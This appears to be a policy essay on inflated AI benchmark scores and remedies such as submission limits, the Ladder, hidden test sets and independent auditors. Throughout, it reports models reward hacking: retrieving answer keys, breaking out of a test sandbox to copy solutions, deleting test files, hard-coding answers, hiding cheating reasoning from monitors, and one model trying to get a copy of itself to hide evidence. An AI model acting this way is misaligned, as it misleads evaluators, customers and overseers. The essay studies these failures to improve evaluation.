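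The reported score also depends on how much cheating the developer's monitor catches. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on more complex software tasks. A developer whose monitor caught 42% of the 12 cheating runs would report a score of about 55%, and one whose monitor caught 65% would report about 52%, though both could truthfully say that they had removed all the cheating they found.

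Some organisations do lower their own scores. Cursor's stricter test cut the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro of any model in the study. Cursor also had something to gain, because Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and names Cursor's own as an example. But if Cursor had wanted only to promote its benchmark, it could have left its own model out.

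The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has less to lose from lower scores, since it has no model to sell. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, its staff read transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes. As far as AISI knows, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. It says this work slows its evaluations and that pressure to move quickly may make such checks difficult.

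### What developers disclose and maintainers rescore

Developers have begun to describe how they check for cheating. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Poolside wrote that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating. It repaired its own copies, offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers and reviewed its runs with an AI judge and by hand. It found no significant cheating, which is the result a developer would prefer.

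*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts how Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answer key. Anthropic disclosed two successful attempts and 16 failed ones. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including a model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. These disclosures help an evaluator judge the model, but readers also need to know which scoring rule produced the headline score.

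Some maintainers do correct old entries. Terminal-Bench's maintainers give a run a score of zero if the model exploited a loophole, for example by finding the solution online. They remove the whole entry if the people who submitted it cheated. They removed one company's entry because its agent contained encrypted solutions, and the company later apologised. They also rescored past runs of another agent, ForgeCode, to zero after finding that it had downloaded solutions.

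A run can only be rescored if there is a record of it, so Terminal-Bench now requires transcripts of all passing runs. An AI judge reads them, and submitters can challenge its findings. Terminal-Bench has since adopted version numbers that show whether an update requires new runs or only regrading. If the maintainers change the tasks or the agent's working environment, everyone has to run the test again. If they only close a loophole in the grading, they can regrade the existing runs. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers helped pay for Terminal-Bench's leaderboard experiments.

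Scale AI made much larger repairs to SWE-bench Pro. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking suspected faults, and the team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Dan and colleagues then ran 11 systems on the new version, and the best scored 99.4%. Blocking published answers lowers scores, but removing tests that reject correct solutions raises them, so nobody can correct an old score by subtracting a fixed number of points. Old results remain in product announcements unless the companies change them.

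### Sakana's faster code and Kimi K3's borrowed answers

In February 2025, Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, announced a system that wrote code for graphics chips, the processors that train and run most AI models. The company claimed that some programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Programmers outside Sakana tried the published code and soon found that some of the gains weren't real. TechCrunch reported that one user had measured a threefold slowdown. An OpenAI researcher was among the critics.

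Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the company's own test, which had accepted code that didn't do all the work. It apologised, strengthened the test and said it would revise its claims. Sakana was in the best position to notice the flaw, since it had written the test and had access to every run, but it also had an impressive result to announce. The outsiders had nothing to lose by checking, and at least one worked for a competitor.

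People are more likely to check a claimed hundredfold speedup than a claimed gain of 10%, so a small false gain might go unnoticed. Evaluators have the same problem when they look for cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes inspecting runs with unusually high scores as one method. This works well when cheating produces such a score, but it can miss a stolen answer that looks like an ordinary pass.

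Kimi K3 was found cheating in August 2026, while the company Frontier Security was testing the model's ability to defend computer systems. A configuration error had left the test connected to the internet, and the model retrieved the published answers instead of solving the task. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) gave no score with or without those answers, so it is unknown how much they inflated the model's score. A grader that looked only at the final answer would have credited the model with a skill it hadn't shown.

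Frontier ran the test, not Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3. Frontier had no reason to protect the model's score, but a security company can benefit from publicity about a dangerous model. Frontier's chief executive said Kimi's lack of safeguards "makes this a very good hacking model", but copying a published answer is weak evidence of hacking skill. The test does show that the model would take an obvious shortcut. Frontier recommended blocking internet access by default and auditing what models do.

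The same thing had happened on other security tests. NIST reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of past hacking-competition problems, and found that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had sometimes succeeded by finding other people's solutions online.

### How often agents take the shortcut

Three studies built tests that made cheating easy to recognise. *ImpossibleBench* used programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The researchers changed the tests to contradict the written instructions and told the models to follow the instructions. In one example, the instructions call for a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime.

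GPT-5 passed 76% of the complex software tasks when the researchers had changed one expected answer, and 54% when they had instead added a test that contradicted an existing one. On short programming problems with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%. These rates measure how often a model cheats when it can't pass honestly, so they can't show how much of an ordinary score comes from cheating. The researchers also let models read and edit the tests and try up to 10 times, which gave them more opportunities to cheat than many benchmarks do.

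Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used 30 tasks that were possible but long, from a program that reads a common data format to a complete operating-system kernel. The agent could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined them. The researchers measured

reward hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

An agent that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 points. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

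One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests. But an agent can also fail the hidden tests after an honest attempt that produced a poor program, so the gap between visible and hidden test scores measures inflated test results better than it measures cheating. This may be why stronger models had smaller gaps, although *ImpossibleBench* found that stronger models generally cheated more.

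*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on three kinds of data-prediction task. Each contained a shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on new data. In two kinds, the agent could also make legitimate predictions without the shortcut. In the third, the labels were random, so an honest agent should have reported that there was nothing to learn. Two AI judges classified the runs, and on average they found reward hacking in 57.1%. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, although many of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments.

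Half the runs included a warning against such shortcuts, which lowered the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The warning had a larger effect on GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. In *ImpossibleBench*, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of short problems from 92% to 1%. The effect of better instructions can vary widely between tests, so an evaluator can't assume that a warning has solved the problem.

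These studies deliberately made cheating tempting. AISI's ordinary cybersecurity tests give a better idea of how often models cheat when nobody has planted a shortcut. According to The Decoder, the five models tested attempted to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI regards these figures as minimums because its monitor may miss some cases. But the figures count attempts, many of which would not have raised a score.

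### When customers meet the same behaviour

Developers also lose when their models cheat on customers' work. A programmer quoted in *ImpossibleBench* complained that an AI assistant had "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the fault. Rogero cites a study by Transluce, an AI research group, that examined real coding sessions for false reports of success and attempts to weaken checks on the model's work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases. At a million sessions a day, almost 20,000 would give a customer good reason to complain or try another product.

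This gives developers a commercial reason to fix the behaviour, and some models have improved. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic also has a safety reason, since it found that models that learned to cheat during training became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

The incentive is weaker for behaviour that customers like. A programmer with a broken product may be glad if the assistant finds a published fix, even though the same search ruins a test of programming skill. Developers can therefore have a good commercial reason to keep behaviour that inflates their benchmark scores. Evaluators can block the search during the test while developers keep it in the product.

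Customers also complain only about cheating they notice. A model trained to stop deleting test files might still write code that works only on the tests. Rogero describes research in which models penalised for reasoning openly about cheating learned to hide that reasoning and cheated anyway. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

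## Scoring rules that make inflation harder

The organisers of a benchmark can make inflated scores harder to get by changing its rules, without changing who runs or funds it. One such rule limits how often a developer may take the test, because each attempt is another chance to score well by luck. In 2015, a team at Baidu got around such a limit in the leading image recognition contest.

### Baidu and the ImageNet limit

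Contestants in the ImageNet challenge wrote software that sorted 100,000 photographs into 1,000 categories. They uploaded their answers to a test server, which held the correct labels and returned a score. ImageNet (2015) quoted the rule from the server's web page: "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week."

ImageNet reported in a fuller notice on June 2 that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015. A limit of two a week would have allowed about 48. On May 11, Baidu announced an error rate of 4.58%, just below Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%. The organisers noticed the irregular activity three days later, more than five months after it began.

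ImageNet's organizers explained that extra submissions let a team pick the luckiest of many similar programs and choose its research methods by looking at test results. Luck alone probably added little. The best of 200 equally good programs with independent errors would have looked about 0.18 percentage points better than it was, and similar programs tend to fail on the same photographs, which makes the gain smaller. But Baidu's lead over Google was only 0.22 points, and the published figures don't show how much Baidu gained by choosing its methods from test results.

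The organisers told Baidu that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked it not to enter for 12 months. Baidu apologised for a "mistake", then dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, for directing junior engineers to exceed the limit. Wu denied cheating. According to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), he read the rule as two submissions per person, which would have allowed the paper's five authors about 260 during the project. The team broke the rule even on that reading, because it made more than 40 submissions in five days in March.

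If a letter reposted on a web forum is genuine, Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, told staff that some of the engineers had heard rumours of other organisations using several accounts and took this to mean that it was acceptable. A submission limit also slows honest teams, who may have to wait days to learn whether a change worked.

### The Ladder

A submission limit rations the information that a developer gets from a test. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed rationing it differently, by releasing a new score only if it is clearly better than the developer's previous best. The organiser chooses a margin, η, and handles each submission in four steps:

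1. Measure its accuracy against the hidden answers.
2. Compare the result with the score now on display for that developer.
3. If the new result is higher by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it.
4. If it isn't, leave the old score on display and don't reveal the new one.

Here is a short invented run with a margin of 1 percentage point.

| Submission | Measured accuracy | Best score on an ordinary leaderboard | Ladder score |
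|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.2% | 70.2% | 70% |
| Equally good version | 69.6% | 70.2% | 70% |
| Another equally good version | 70.9% | 70.9% | 70% |
| Better model | 72.3% | 72.3% | 72% |
| Slightly better model | 72.8% | 72.8% | 72% |

The third submission gains 0.7 points through luck on the ordinary leaderboard but nothing on the Ladder, so the developer has less reason to keep submitting near-copies. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the Ladder also hides the developer's real improvement of half a point until a submission scores above 73%.

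The method works because the displayed score can't rise very often. With a margin of 1 point it can go up at most about 100 times, however many models the developer submits, so the developer can't learn much about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt proved that after t submissions to a test with n questions, the chance that the displayed score differs from the best true accuracy so far by more than ε + η is at most

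exp(1 + (1/η + 2) log(4t/η) − 2ε²n)

This chance falls as the test gets larger and rises as the margin gets smaller, because a smaller margin lets the score change more often. With the best choice of margin, the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of n.

For a test of ImageNet's size and 200 submissions, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the displayed score is within about 7 percentage points of the truth, which is far too loose to distinguish 4.58% from 4.8%. But the guarantee covers the worst case, in which a developer uses every released score to work out the answers, and it hardly weakens as submissions increase. With 20,000 submissions, the margin is still only about 8 points. An ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error would grow tenfold over the same range, because it is proportional to the square root of the number of submissions. Hardt (2017),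 in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the guarantee by adding randomness, so that the error shrinks as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of test examples.

Blum and Hardt also designed a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, and tried it on 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The ranking barely changed, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Few teams had overfitted in that contest, so the trial suggests that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition, but it doesn't show whether the Ladder prevents cheating. A simulated attack provided some evidence that it does. The ordinary leaderboard made random answers look skilful, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce.

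The proof assumes that each developer has one account. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, extended the proof to developers with several accounts and found that the error bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts. Baidu's 30 accounts would have roughly tripled the bound. A developer who opened a new account for every submission would get at least as much information as from an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that requires every submission, whoever sent it, to beat the scores already on the leaderboard by the margin. However, a newcomer whose model only matched an established one would then get no score of its own.

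Repeated testing may also be a smaller problem than the theory suggests. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on one part of the test set and decides the winner on another part, kept hidden until the end. The two scores usually agreed closely, and even among the top entries the gap was typically under 1 percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions included a contest with only 90 public test examples. But Kaggle's contestants could not win a prize by overfitting to the public part. A developer who can put a public score in a press release has a stronger incentive to overfit, and 1 point can be enough to take first place.

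The Ladder also needs an organiser who holds the answers and does the grading. But developers run many AI benchmarks themselves and can repeat them as often as they like before anyone else sees a score.

### Secret questions and public methods

A hidden test set removes most of the benefit of contamination, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. But outsiders can't check the questions either. OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in 82 tasks of SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tasks and the tests. If the benchmark's owner had kept them secret, only the owner could have found those faults, and might have preferred not to look for them.

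In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose dividing a benchmark into content and design to combine the benefits of public and private benchmarks. They would keep the content, including the questions and answers, private and publish the design, which covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their model is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

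They compare four AI evaluations with this ideal.

| Evaluation | Questions | Methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's face recognition test | Secret, often even afterwards | Published protocols and detailed reports | Outsiders see little of the specific tasks |
| Scale AI's SEAL | Secret | Broad categories public, details hidden | Scale also sells training data |
| Chatbot Arena | New ones from users | Largely public | Developers can tune models to a known ranking formula |
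| Stanford's HELM | Almost all public | Fully documented | Developers can train on the questions |

Test questions are harder to keep secret in AI than in a school exam. A student forgets most of them, but an evaluator who tests a commercial model usually has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the developer can record it. A hidden test is therefore fully hidden only the first time a company's model takes it. Truong and colleagues recommend replacing questions regularly and limiting repeated exposure. SEAL goes further and blocks models that may have seen its questions.

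The paper is less clear about scoring formulas. It counts the method of combining results as content, and argues from Arena's experience that benchmark owners should hide it. But it also lists scoring methods among the things they should publish. An owner could adjust a secret formula to favor a paying customer. The paper reviews an economic model that includes a possible compromise. The owner announces two possible sets of weights, such as 80% coding and 20% science or the reverse, and picks one at random after developers submit their AI models. A developer who concentrated on coding might then find that it counts for only 20% of the score. In the economic model, this can work better than any fixed public formula if developers dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the owner does.

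In other models in the review, secrecy backfires. Developers who can pool what they learn from their scores work out a fixed hidden test faster than those who can't, which would probably favor companies with many AI models to submit. A secret test can also become less accurate if its owner misjudges what developers believe about it.

Whoever holds the questions also has to be trustworthy. Epoch AI kept FrontierMath from the public but not from OpenAI, which had paid for it. An owner can let outsiders check past work by publishing each set of questions after retiring it, but then has to write a new set.

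### New tasks and altered tasks

Newly written questions make memorised answers useless, and altered ones can expose them, as the edited Terminal-Bench task did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Good questions are expensive, and a new set may be harder or easier than the last, so scores from different editions aren't directly comparable. Rankings are more stable. Moritz Hardt writes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that when researchers retrained the main image-recognition designs from the ImageNet era on a deliberately different dataset, the accuracies changed but the ranking didn't. Hardt warns that this stability does not extend to today's multi-task benchmarks.

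Some benchmarks collect new questions that current models get wrong, so that the test gets harder as models improve. However, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of the same institute's research, reports a proof that progress on such a test can stall after a few rounds.

Hardt suggests that the evaluator fine-tune every model on the same practice material for the task before testing it. A developer that had already trained heavily on similar questions would lose most of its advantage, because its rivals would get the same preparation. This is meant to counter benchmaxxing, which hidden questions don't prevent. But it would do little about a model that had memorised the actual answers, and the scores would reflect how good a model could become with practice, not how good it is when a customer buys it. The evaluator would also need permission to train other companies' models.

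### Publishing every result

Selection bias depends on hiding the results that weren't chosen. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues asked Arena to stop developers from withdrawing scores, permanently display the scores of all private variants, and make developers disclose how many variants they had tested. Readers could then judge whether luck alone might explain a company's lead.

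Arena replied that it has always published results only for models the public can use, and that early feedback helps developers find their best models. The second point is a serious objection, because a developer who expects every failed experiment to appear under its name will try fewer unusual ideas or test them elsewhere. Large companies can hire their own raters, but a small developer that relies on Arena's free voters can't. A rule meant to help small developers could therefore hurt them most.

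Publishing only the number of variants would avoid much of this, because the failures would stay private. Readers could compare that number with the most variants a developer could have tested without undermining its lead, which Yang and Chen's method estimates. They would still have to guess how similar the variants were. Developers could also do their early testing elsewhere and enter only a few finalists, but luck would then affect the published score less, because Arena's voters would be choosing the winner from a smaller field.

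Singh and colleagues also want a strict cap on private variants. If the variants were equally good and the standard error were 10 points, testing three instead of 27 would cut the expected gain from luck from 20 points to about 8. Singh and colleagues would apply the cap to the whole company instead of to each type or size of model, because an outsider who reaches a model through the company's servers can't verify its type or size. ImageNet's experience with accounts also supports a company-wide cap. Unlike publishing the results, a cap would also limit a developer's opportunity to learn which style voters like.

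### Mandatory contamination reports

A benchmark owner could refuse to list a score unless the developer had searched its training data for the benchmark's questions and published the result. To get a score listed, developers who prefer not to look would have to do the search or lie about it.

The search itself requires few resources, but developers could easily make the report misleading by choosing a way of counting matches that made the leakage look small, so the benchmark's owner would have to specify the method. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* points out that the training data of leading closed models is proprietary, so outsiders can't verify how much of a benchmark it contains. Getting models to recite test questions would let outsiders catch only some false reports.

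### How the tasks are combined

Many benchmarks consist of dozens of separate tasks, and the formula that combines the task scores into one ranking affects how much a developer can gain from contaminating a few tasks. Suppose model A scores 60% on each of ten tasks and model B scores 55%. If B's developer trains it on the answers to two tasks and it scores 100% on them, its average rises to 64% and it takes the lead. If the ranking instead counts how many tasks each model wins, the size of each margin doesn't matter, and B still trails by two wins to eight.

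*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* compares four formulas on real results. Average win rate is the share of models that a model equals or beats on each task, averaged over all tasks. Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it equals or beats each rival on at least half the tasks. For each model, the researchers calculated the smallest number of tasks it would need to train on to reach first place. The table shows the median.

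| Formula | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Average win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The results for models near the top matter more, since their developers have the best chance of coming first. When the 22 models on MMLU were ranked by average score, three of them (14%), including the existing leader, could be in first place after training on five subjects or fewer. When they were ranked by average win rate, only the leader (5%) could.

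These calculations assume that training on a task gives a model a perfect score on it and doesn't lower its scores on the others. Real contamination usually helps less, so a developer would often need to contaminate more tasks than the table shows. The researchers also proved that, under average win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to contaminate is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because ordinary software solved the cases they examined.

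An organiser can change the formula with little effort by recalculating the ranking from scores it already has. But under average win rate, a model's result depends on which other models are in the comparison, so adding several weak ones can change the order at the top. Partly for this reason, HELM, which began with average win rate, used average scores for a newer leaderboard in 2025. Under pairwise majority, other models don't affect how any two compare, but the results can form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No formula helps much if a web crawler has picked up most of a benchmark at once.

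### Which practices the rules would have stopped

| Practice | Most useful rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's 200 submissions | A limit per organisation, with checks on who owns each account | Stops most of them |
| Meta's 27 private variants | A cap, or publication of the number tested | Reduces or reveals the luck |
| Llama 4's special chat version | A requirement to test the model that customers get | Stops it |
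| ERNIE's memorised questions | Hidden or newly written questions | Removes most of the benefit |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's knowledge of hidden rules | Altered tasks | Exposes it |
| Copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro | Tasks with no published solution | Stops it until someone publishes one |
| OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems | Questions that the funder never receives | Removes the advantage on those questions |
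| Raters who choose the more polished answer | None of these | None |
| Safety tests cut short by a launch date | None of these | None |

Arena has already adopted the rule for the Llama 4 case. Arena (2026) also requires developers who publish a score before release to give it access to the model for at least 30 days.

The problem in the last two rows is that hurried raters and safety testers have too little time to find out what is wrong. Hidden questions and submission limits address a different problem, by stopping a developer from learning or choosing too much. Requiring a minimum amount of checking would help more than any of the rules above, but someone would have to pay for it.

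Most of the other rules depend on an organiser willing to enforce them against an important participant. ImageNet's organisers worked at universities, and wrote that they could not work with any team to interpret or review its results because they had to stay neutral. They could ask Baidu to stay away for a year without losing a client, whereas Arena could lose a customer if it did the same.

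## Changing who pays and appoints the evaluator

New scoring rules leave an evaluator just as dependent on the companies it grades. A regulator could go further and bar companies from choosing or paying their evaluators. Economists tried this with pollution audits in India, and their experiment is the best available evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

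Since 1996, many heavily polluting factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year to measure pollution in the air and wastewater.

According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), regulators, auditors and factories all considered audit reports unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Audit staff needed relevant degrees, each team had to renew its certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common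 kind in the study. At the prices factories paid, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
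2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

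Near the end, the engineers also visited some factories that had stayed in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both arrangements.

### What changed in the reports and in the rivers

Under the old system, auditors tended to report that a factory was just within the law. This was clearest for particulate matter (soot and dust), where auditors had reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit, but the engineers found that 59% did.

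| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of all readings that auditors reported as legal, compared with the engineers | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more readings just under the particulate limit than the engineers found.

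Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the pool paid them. The improvement therefore can't be due only to more honest firms joining the new system.

Pollution was also lower in the new system. About six months after the last audits, its factories polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few very dirty factories in the old system account for part of this difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimated difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

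The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, probably because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off a factory's power. For readings up to 1.5 times the limit, the figure was under 10%.

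### Why nobody knows which change mattered most

The researchers introduced the changes as a package and had too few factories to test each separately. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor with higher pay but no checks could pocket the extra money. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win clients even with some repeat visits. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price could not afford to take the measurements.

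Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. Reported pollution in the new system drifted down during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The old system had no such jump. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at once, so anything else that changed there at that time could have contributed.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The pool held money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether factories would accept a charge to fund it. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but consider these figures far from definitive.

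The Gujarat results show that professional qualifications, limits on repeat business and the threat of losing a licence were not enough to ensure accurate audits while factories chose and paid their auditors. AI policy relies heavily on similar safeguards.

### What happened when borrowers began paying for ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors once paid for these ratings, but now the companies that issue bonds usually do. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) studied this change at Standard & Poor's (S&P), which began charging issuers in 1974, four years after its rival Moody's.

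Jiang and colleagues used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bond. While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once issuers paid both, the difference disappeared. They found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where higher expected fees or a weaker borrower gave it a greater conflict of interest. A general change in S&P's standards would not easily explain that pattern.

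Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, however. An issuer that pays an agency may also give it more private information, and a better-informed agency might have good reason to be more optimistic. In support of this, agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults after the change, relative to agencies paid by investors. An AI developer could similarly share more with an evaluator it pays than with one it doesn't, so ending the financial tie might leave the evaluator with less information unless the law also guaranteed access.

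Charging the people who use the ratings creates a different conflict of interest. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study in which participants' ratings leaned towards the interests of the investor who was their client. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. AI customers and insurers could also pay for audits, but an evaluator working for them might come to favour the results they want.

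### More graders and kinder grades

If the graded company chooses the grader, a new grader can win business by grading generously. Competition is therefore an unreliable cure for bad grading, though people often propose it.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. HKUST's *Market power and credit ratings globally and Japan* (2023) describes a similar result. After a Japanese agency gained official recognition in the United States, S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to its ratings elsewhere.

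The evidence on whether competition inflates credit ratings is mixed. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. In *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, which covers government debt from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Regulatory pressure also weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

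More competition can therefore make grades more generous, but doesn't always. For AI, this means training more evaluators is useful mainly if developers can't choose among them. If evaluators were assigned at random, a lenient one would get no more work than a strict one.

The reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis left issuers choosing and paying the agencies that rated them. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay up front, which made it harder to withhold a fee over a disappointing rating. The Dodd-Frank Act later restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated. But issuers could still choose a friendlier agency next time. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party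 auditors.

### What the EU code promises evaluators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules for outside testing of AI. It is voluntary, since developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules, including by recalling a model, were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

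The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. Under it, developers should test a model themselves and also have independent external evaluators test it. The developer chooses the evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

The definition of "independent" in the glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) rules out any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, but it doesn't specify how much income from a developer counts as dependence. An evaluator that earns 5% of its income from one lab might qualify as independent, while one that earns 60% shouldn't. The wording could also exclude evaluators that need a lab's permission to do their work, which would disqualify almost everyone who tests unreleased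 models.

Under the code's generous access terms, evaluators should get enough computing and engineering support and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activity, its reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests, but METR had ten with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

The code's rules on publication have gaps. The developer's report to the AI Office must include or link to any available outside reports, and the evaluator keeps control over publishing its findings. But this applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and those could include a contract giving the developer a right of approval, like the one METR disclosed for GPT-5.6 Sol. For tests after release, the code says a developer can't normally block publication for more than 30 business days, and it forbids legal or technical retaliation.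 It would be hard to accuse a developer of either kind of retaliation for not inviting a critical evaluator back.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The factory | Researchers, at random | The developer, which must explain its choice |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | No set payer, but the evaluator must not depend on the developer financially |
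| Who repeats the test | Nobody, routinely | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | Nobody, routinely |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year | None |

The code gives the AI Office some means of checking. The developer must supply at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the office asks. If a model cheated in 12% of its runs, five random examples would have a 47% chance of including at least one of those runs, and 50 examples would have a more than 99% chance. Someone at the office would still have to recognise the cheating.

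A developer can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. The second is when the new model is as safe as one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on capability benchmarks, within a small margin of error. This gives a developer that wants to avoid outside testing an incentive to keep those scores low.

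### American states and the auditor a developer hires

According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither requires a yearly independent audit. A developer covered by these laws can still decide whether to invite an outside evaluator, which one, and on what terms.

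StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California laws signed in September created a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. A registry can help customers recognise qualified auditors, but certification didn't make Gujarat's auditors honest.

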